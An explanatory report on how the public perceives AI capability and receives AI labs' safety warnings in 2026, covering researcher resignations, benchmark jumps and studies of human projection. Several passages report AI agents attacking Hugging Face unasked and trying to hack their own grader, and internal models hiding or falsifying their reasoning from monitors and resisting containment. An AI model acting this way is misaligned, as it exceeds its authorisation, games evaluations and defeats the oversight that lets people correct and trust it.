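# Public perception of AI capability and the reception of safety warnings from AI labs

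## The warnings of September 2026 and the questions they raised

AI labs are the few companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them tell the public that such systems could cause a catastrophe. The most capable general AI models at a given time are called frontier models. A safety warning is a public statement by a lab or its staff that its own or similar systems could cause serious harm. How people respond to such a warning depends partly on what they believe AI can do and partly on how they judge a company that calls the product it sells dangerous. Both questions drew wide attention in September 2026, when a resigning researcher, several of his former colleagues and the heads of two labs issued warnings within about two weeks.

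### The events of September

The industry was already uneasy. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). That month, lab employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatures, while *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,300. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) presented his remark alongside the events of the following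 Tuesday.

On Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives softened their language for the press and admitted to fear in private. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly.

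Coxon wrote that a remedy "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes his thread at length. This was more conditional than the call for a pause that many reports attributed to him. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as complaining that the labs' safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure around it. He did not call the work a sham. He told a reporter the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the race would do later.

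Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that night. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the probability at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) presents his lower bound as a point estimate in its headline, although the article does report his view that the risk from current models is low. Other accounts changed the period to "this decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, whereas Coxon was referring to the current decade, which had about four years left.

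Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Such support from inside was unusual. Jan Leike's post with a similar message when he left OpenAI in May 2024 reached about 6 million views, while Coxon's had 169 million by 13 September. Paddo attributes the difference to current employees confirming what Coxon said. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives more weight to the rising stakes of AI during 2026, which had made outsiders more willing to listen. His examples are the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's announcement that September of a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Lambert also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. These explanations are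 compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

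Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as they could. He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo interprets the agreement as covering only the diagnosis, and the texts support this. Coxon had contemplated a ban on improving capabilities and objected to private companies making such decisions alone, whereas Amodei proposed that improvement continue at a slower rate, monitored by evaluators.

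OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, at what Stanciuc describes as its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said the two main dangers were that people lose control of the future to AI and that AI concentrates power in too few hands. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised that it would do so again.

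At the same meeting, Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He immediately added that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry for preventing these risks". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also reports that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they began calling for a slower pace.

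### Earlier warnings, and what the companies had to gain

Labs had been issuing similar warnings for years. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

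Suspicion of the warnings also predated September. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of locking in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. After the September statements, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked "What do they have to gain?" in a 27 September story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

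Burke answered that the companies might gain politically before the November midterm elections, and financially from their coming stock market listings. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. The companies' spokespeople replied that Anthropic had been asking for regulation for several years and that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. President Donald Trump dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

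Burke also quoted Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and objected that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people". She did not argue that the warnings were false. The distinction between existential risk and present harms is part of most of the dispute. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Present harms are those that people already attribute to AI, including job loss, surveillance, military use and damage to children.

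Existential risk is thus wider than extinction, and confusing the two causes many misunderstandings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". More than half of the respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. Hubinger's figure was also upwards of 10%, but it is not directly comparable because it was for the killing of all humans within ten years.

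### What users see and what the labs see

Two days after Coxon's posts, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that for many people AI was "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". They imagined two observers. One is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to polish emails, and cannot see what the fuss is about. The other works at Anthropic, uses rapidly improving systems all day, and spends evenings discussing with colleagues whether those systems will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

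VandeHei and Allen's sketch is journalism and measures nothing, but it describes a real difficulty. The perception gap is the difference between what people believe AI can do and what tests show the strongest systems can do. The manager in the sketch underestimates AI, but people can also overestimate it, including those who work at labs. Lambert thinks highly of many lab researchers' past forecasts, but finds that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy" and expects this to distort their judgement of technical progress.

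Part of the gap comes from internal models, which a lab has built and uses but has not released to the public. VandeHei and Allen write that labs work with unreleased models for weeks before anyone outside sees them, and have early training results on later models months ahead. In early September, for example, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. When a lab's staff warn about systems at that stage, outsiders can't test the systems themselves and have to judge the speaker instead.

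That judgement tends to go badly for the labs, however they make their case. People who are told that today's AI will transform their lives compare the promise with their own experience, while those warned that future AI could be catastrophic ask, in the columnists' words, "Then why are you racing to build it?"

### Sincerity, benefit and truth

It is reasonable to ask what the companies have to gain from their warnings, but whether they benefit, whether they are sincere and whether the warnings are true are separate questions. Evidence on one may be nearly useless for answering another.

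The September evidence that the warnings were sincere is fairly good, at least for the researchers. Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and Marks, who were well placed to confirm this, did so. Coxon also made the claim at some financial cost. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The evidence for Amodei is older. Alexander points to a 2013 transcript in which Amodei debated strategy on superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry.

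The labs' decision to keep building AI is weaker evidence that their warnings are insincere than it seems. Amodei's stated reason for building it is that a careful company which abstained would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. That reasoning may seem convenient, and Coxon resigned partly over a version of it, but someone who accepts it can sincerely fear the technology and still build it.

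The benefit of issuing a warning has to be assessed separately for each speaker. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice is not evidence about the motives of the companies. By Burke's account, they treated his post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders, but it is unclear whether such warnings help or hurt them. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose risks to investors before they list, perhaps including existential ones, and VandeHei and Allen describe labs in "full panic" that public opinion was turning against them.

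Neither answer decides whether the warnings are true, because an honest speaker can still be mistaken. Lambert holds that Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions", but he considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He also thinks lab researchers overrate recursive self-improvement because they overlook human bottlenecks in building models, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. A self-interested speaker can also be right, since Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing have no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

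How far anyone can check a warning depends on what it claims. The Hugging Face break-in is a past event, and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has investigated it. Amodei's fear about a botnet covers a specific period, roughly March to September 2027, by which time tests of the newest agents should show whether they have come near such a capability. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, close to the 10% that the typical machine learning researcher gave in a 2022 survey, cited by Nolan, for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI. The agreement makes his figure less unusual, but both numbers are judgements, and no experiment yet measures the risk.

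## Why most people never see the strongest systems at work

Someone like the manager VandeHei and Allen imagined, who uses AI to polish emails, may never see the strongest systems at work. A lab may keep a new model to itself, then offer it to a few partners, then charge for it. The product the manager opens may run an older model. Even if it runs the newest one, polishing an email is a poor test of it. Most users would therefore underestimate what AI can do even if nobody concealed anything.

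### From the lab to the chat window

At first, only a model's developer can use it, and the public may hear about it before anyone outside can try it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was so strong at hacking that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating. A model gets that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

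Selected partners are often the next to get a model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following days to software developers and ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, but did not list free users. Anthropic had also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April.

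Far more people miss the strongest systems because they don't pay for them. In February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. Roughly one user in eighteen paid, or about one in fifteen counting the 9 million paying business users reported in *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). OpenAI did not expect this to change quickly. It forecast that 8.5% of weekly users would pay in 2030, according to *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*.

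Part of the reason is where users live. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of them are outside the United States and Canada. For markets such as India, OpenAI sells a cheaper plan called Go at about $5 a month. Go was also missing from the launch list for GPT-6 Astra, so even a paying customer may not have the newest model. OpenAI last stated its subscriber count in March 2026, according to the company blog Airefs, so that figure is getting old.

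Some products run an older model than users would guess. On 10 April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode used a much older and weaker model. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it answered April 2024. Willison (2026) concluded that the model was from the era of GPT-4o, which made it about two years old. A model's description of itself is fairly weak evidence, but the answer fits voice mode's poor performance at the time. Willison remarked that the AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one, so users have little reason to suspect that it is a weaker model.

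Other people have a current model but never ask it for anything hard. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, in which guidance made up 28.3% of conversations, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Older models could already do much of this passably. Far fewer people use agents. In February 2026 Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, had 1.6 million weekly users, or about one for every 560 people who used ChatGPT. Codex's user count had more than tripled since the start of the year, and it leaves out other companies' agents, so the proportion using any agent is probably a good deal higher now. It would still have to rise enormously before the typical user had watched an agent work.

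### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, made a similar point that month, which Fortune (2026) summarised as a mismatch between powerful models and the shallow way most people use them. Simo, also writing for OpenAI, said in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day.

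OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* draws on usage records to compare the median Plus subscriber with a "power user" at the 95th percentile of the same plan. The power user uses seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities". In a companion report on Europe, OpenAI (2026) measures these in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it works through a problem. The power user also uses almost three times as much thinking per message, so sending more messages explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* finds that some countries use three times as much thinking per person as others, and that income alone does not explain the gap.

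These ratios do not show what share of users ever turn on a reasoning mode. They also measure how much computation people use, not how much they gain from it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavy use of reasoning with productivity and would itself benefit most if people used more of it. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* links the message to the company's plans to sell assistants and automated workflows. Both criticisms seem fair. Almost any product has customers who use it many times more than the median customer, and some median users of AI may have no hard problems to give it.

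Anthropic's economic report of March 2026 found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Some of this must be selection, since people who get poor results tend to give up. But if practice helps at all, a newcomer's first results with a strong model will fall short of what it can do.

The overhang also differs from the perception gap. An accountant may know exactly how good AI has become at mathematics and have no use for it. The two are connected because people form many of their beliefs about AI by using it, and light use shows them little of what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had already said that most of the world saw AI as chatbots and better search.

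### Karpathy's diagnosis

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, gave the fullest account of how access and subject matter combine. In a post on X he described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and had let it shape their views too much. They laughed at its invented facts and at videos of voice mode struggling with whether to drive or walk to a car wash. Those free or outdated models, he argued, were a poor guide to the best agents of 2026, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

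Karpathy thought that even paying $200 a month for the best models would not close the gap, because much of the improvement was in highly technical work. Search, writing and advice, which make up most ordinary use, had improved far less. The people who saw the change both paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They could give a model control of a computer and watch it finish work they would have expected to take days or weeks. They therefore took the models' abilities, speed of improvement and consequences for computer security much more seriously. Karpathy also wrote, half in jest, that they were the most prone to "AI Psychosis".

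The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes Karpathy's example of voice mode fumbling the silliest questions while the paid Codex model works for an hour and coherently restructures an entire code base. On this account, casual users and professionals both accurately report what they have seen, but they argue about "AI" as if they had used the same system.

Karpathy was generalising from his own feed on X, and he belongs to the impressed group himself. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents. It also describes a group that fits neither of his categories, the "resisters", who understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it. Seeing the strongest systems at work may therefore raise someone's estimate of what AI can do without making them like it more. Still,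 the access figures and the voice mode case support his point about old and free models, and later test results support much of what he wrote about technical work.

### Why code, mathematics and security improve fastest

Karpathy gave two reasons for the uneven progress. The first concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Labs can do this for a vast number of tasks, as long as the scoring is automatic, cheap and usually right.

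Code suits the method well because a lab can run tests on a finished program and see whether it passes. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with a known solution, and proof-checking software such as Lean can verify a whole argument. In a security exercise, the simulated network can record whether the model reached its goal. No comparable program can mark a letter of condolence or advice about changing careers. People have to judge those, which is slow, and they often disagree. In an earlier essay, summarised by The Decoder, Karpathy argued that the tasks AI can automate are those whose results someone can verify, even if nobody can specify how to do them.

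His second reason was money. Businesses pay well for help with technical work, so the labs put most of their people on improving it.

Both reasons are plausible, though Karpathy did not estimate how much each contributes. The features that make a task easy to train on also make it easy to measure, so some of the apparent difference between mathematics and writing may exist because there is no good way to measure writing quality. The Decoder allows for this when it describes the gains in checkable fields as larger and "especially measurable".

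### A jump that an email would not reveal

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results that show how much AI can improve without most people seeing it. AISI had built Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run that finished.

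*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network, AISI's hardest, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

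Some test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would probably be harder to break into. But these conditions do not explain why two models succeeded every time at something another model never managed.

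A jump from never succeeding to always succeeding can also exaggerate the underlying change. To attack a whole network, a model has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, had 32. A model that completed each step independently with a probability of 90% would finish the chain about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 73% of the time. Real models can go back and retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. In April AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts, although it completed 22 steps on average.

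Other comparisons of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra show smaller gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second evaluator, Irregular, found large improvements on several sets of security tasks, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones. OpenAI's launch announcement reports a gain of about seven percentage points on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates an ordinary computer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a difference of only four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

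| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy network, completed runs solved | none | all 11 | Constantin |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, general score | 162 | 166 | Lee |

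Someone who used the models for email would probably have noticed very little difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though they might have noticed a change of tone. This is an inference, since none of these tests covers email, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already write a competent message to a client, which left little room for improvement. Someone who let the model operate their computer would have had a better chance of noticing the difference, because GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

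Even a curious user would have had trouble finding the improvement in hacking, because the public versions have safeguards against such requests. AISI saw the full ability only because it tested with the safeguards disabled. Few people would want OpenAI to remove them, so there is no responsible way to show the public first-hand the ability behind some of the most serious warnings.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

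Mathematics has a longer record of the same kind of progress. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each condensing a few weeks of research into one question with an answer that a computer can check. A model must submit a short program that returns the answer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives it one point or none.

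*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared on 11 July 2025. Epoch AI then thought that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which would be 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

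There are two reasons to examine this rise closely. Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026, correcting 12 of the original 50 problems and removing 7, so the early and late scores come from slightly different sets of problems. But even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 62% in 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in the original version. That access might have helped OpenAI's own models, but it does not explain Claude's score of 90.2%, because Claude's developer is a competitor without that access.

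Even when AI systems saturate a mathematics benchmark, many mathematical problems remain unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. A newspaper reader could take this as a 97% failure rate, while a mathematician would be more likely to notice that a machine working alone had solved two problems nobody had solved before.

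Most people find even the 97.6% hard to interpret, because only a specialist can tell how difficult a problem in algebraic geometry is. By contrast, anyone can see when a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word. Only a tiny fraction of the public could have seen this improvement in their own work, and everyone else has to learn of it from headlines.

### What outsiders can confirm about internal models

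The gap between public and internal models became news on 24 November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both labs had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Internal tests had found the models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

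OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In these replies, neither company disputed that its internal models were much stronger.

Outsiders can confirm part of this from what the models have produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, so it is very good evidence that Anthropic had a model of extraordinary mathematical ability that the public could not use. Mills also attributes the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models.

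A famous proof can show that a model is capable of something, but it reveals much less about how the model performs in general, including how often it would succeed and at what cost. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing partly on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, note that labs publicise successes and seldom failures, so nobody outside knows how many problems a model attempted. Labs also often leave out the cost and how far human experts guided the work.

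The claims about control are even harder to check. Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not to show what share of either workforce "many employees" represents. Checking whether a model has become impossible to contain would require test records that the labs hold.

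Outsiders have sometimes been able to check a lab's claims later. In August they had only OpenAI's word for Astra's hacking ability. By December AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, on a version that was not yet public, so independent checks can happen before a release if the lab permits them.

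Mills reports that people at both labs were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Companies might then sell access through specialised products for business or science. Withholding the models could be safer, but ordinary users would no longer get them a few weeks or months after the labs do, and the public would depend almost entirely on evaluators like AISI to check whether the labs' descriptions were true.

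## How people judge AI from the mistakes they see

Few people read evaluators' reports. Most judge AI by what they have seen it do, in their own use or in a shared clip, and an absurd mistake is easier to remember than a competent email. People then draw conclusions about tasks they have never seen the system attempt, an inference that would often be sensible if the system were a person.

### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

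ChatGPT passed an operations exam from the Wharton business school, yet at one time it could not count the r's in "strawberry". Counting letters is easy for people, so someone who sees only the miscount may assume that it is easy for machines too. They may then conclude that a system that fails at it has low ability, and that harder work such as mathematical research is far beyond it.

This reasoning works well for judging people. Suppose a strong pupil gets an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and a weak pupil gets it wrong 20% of the time. On a hard problem, the strong pupil fails 60% of the time and the weak pupil 95%. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy sum, but only about 1.6 times as likely to fail the hard problem. Failing the easy sum is therefore much better evidence of low ability. By the same logic, solving a hard problem is better evidence of high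 ability than solving an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the transfer of this reasoning to machines "human projection". In their model, a person expects a task's difficulty for AI to be λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its true difficulty for AI), where λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the person projects. At λ = 0 the person judges the difficulty for AI correctly, and at λ = 1 they assume that tasks are exactly as hard for AI as for humans.

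Projection misleads people because AI has uneven capability, often called jaggedness. It is far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard or easier. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it reads text in chunks that usually contain several letters. In a stranger example from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Anthropic's agent Claude Code failed repeatedly at a chess endgame task. It didn't check its proposed positions with the chess library it had already imported, though a human programmer probably would have. The paper concludes that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

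How hard people find a task seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI across different kinds of task, such as counting letters and proving theorems. Within one field, it is still somewhat useful. GPT-6 Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4 than on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which mathematicians had also failed to solve.

### Experiments on projection

To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems, almost regardless of how hard people found them.

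In December 2023 the researchers paid people to predict these results accurately. Of the participants, 911 predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Those judging ChatGPT expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. When the share of people failing a problem rose by 10 percentage points, expectations fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for a person. Participants therefore assumed that problems hard for people would also be hard for ChatGPT, though perhaps only in part.

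About 800 participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for a second, hard problem. As the theory predicts, failing an easy problem lowered expectations more than failing a hard one. The estimated difference between the easiest and hardest failures was about 5 points, compared with about 13 points for successes, so seeing AI solve a hard problem may distort beliefs more than seeing it fail an easy one.

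The clearest evidence about silly mistakes comes from a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the answers equally useless, but only some of the misunderstandings were ones a reasonable person might make. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable misunderstanding, while advice on baby food is not.

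The unreasonable errors reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. About 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) went on to use Dewey, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful.

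*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered many more subjects, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated how likely an AI model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, since few people think that a model's knowledge of a sitcom shows how well it can do arithmetic.

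People were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one. A statistical model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the responses estimated the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of their examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

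A single answer may have little effect on expectations about unrelated tasks, but longer experience with one system carries over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed in advance for each task. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as fast as the evidence justified.

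Because people revise their opinions of AI slowly and labs replace their models every few months, an opinion formed on an old model will stay out of date for a long time. An AI's good record may also count for less than a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. Past successes raised expectations most when people believed the results came from a human.

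Some of these experiments used models that are now three years old, and Biswas and colleagues used no real model. This is a limited weakness, because the experiments measured how people reason. But the size of the resulting mistake depends on the model, so readers can't assume that the 82% or 65% figure holds for the systems of late 2026.

### How the same habit produces too much trust

If people assume that one ability explains all of an AI's results, they will expect an AI that succeeds at a hard task to succeed at every easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people who made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to an AI or a human. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both hard and easy problems, while humans succeeded 23% of the time on the hard ones and 78% on the easy ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems.

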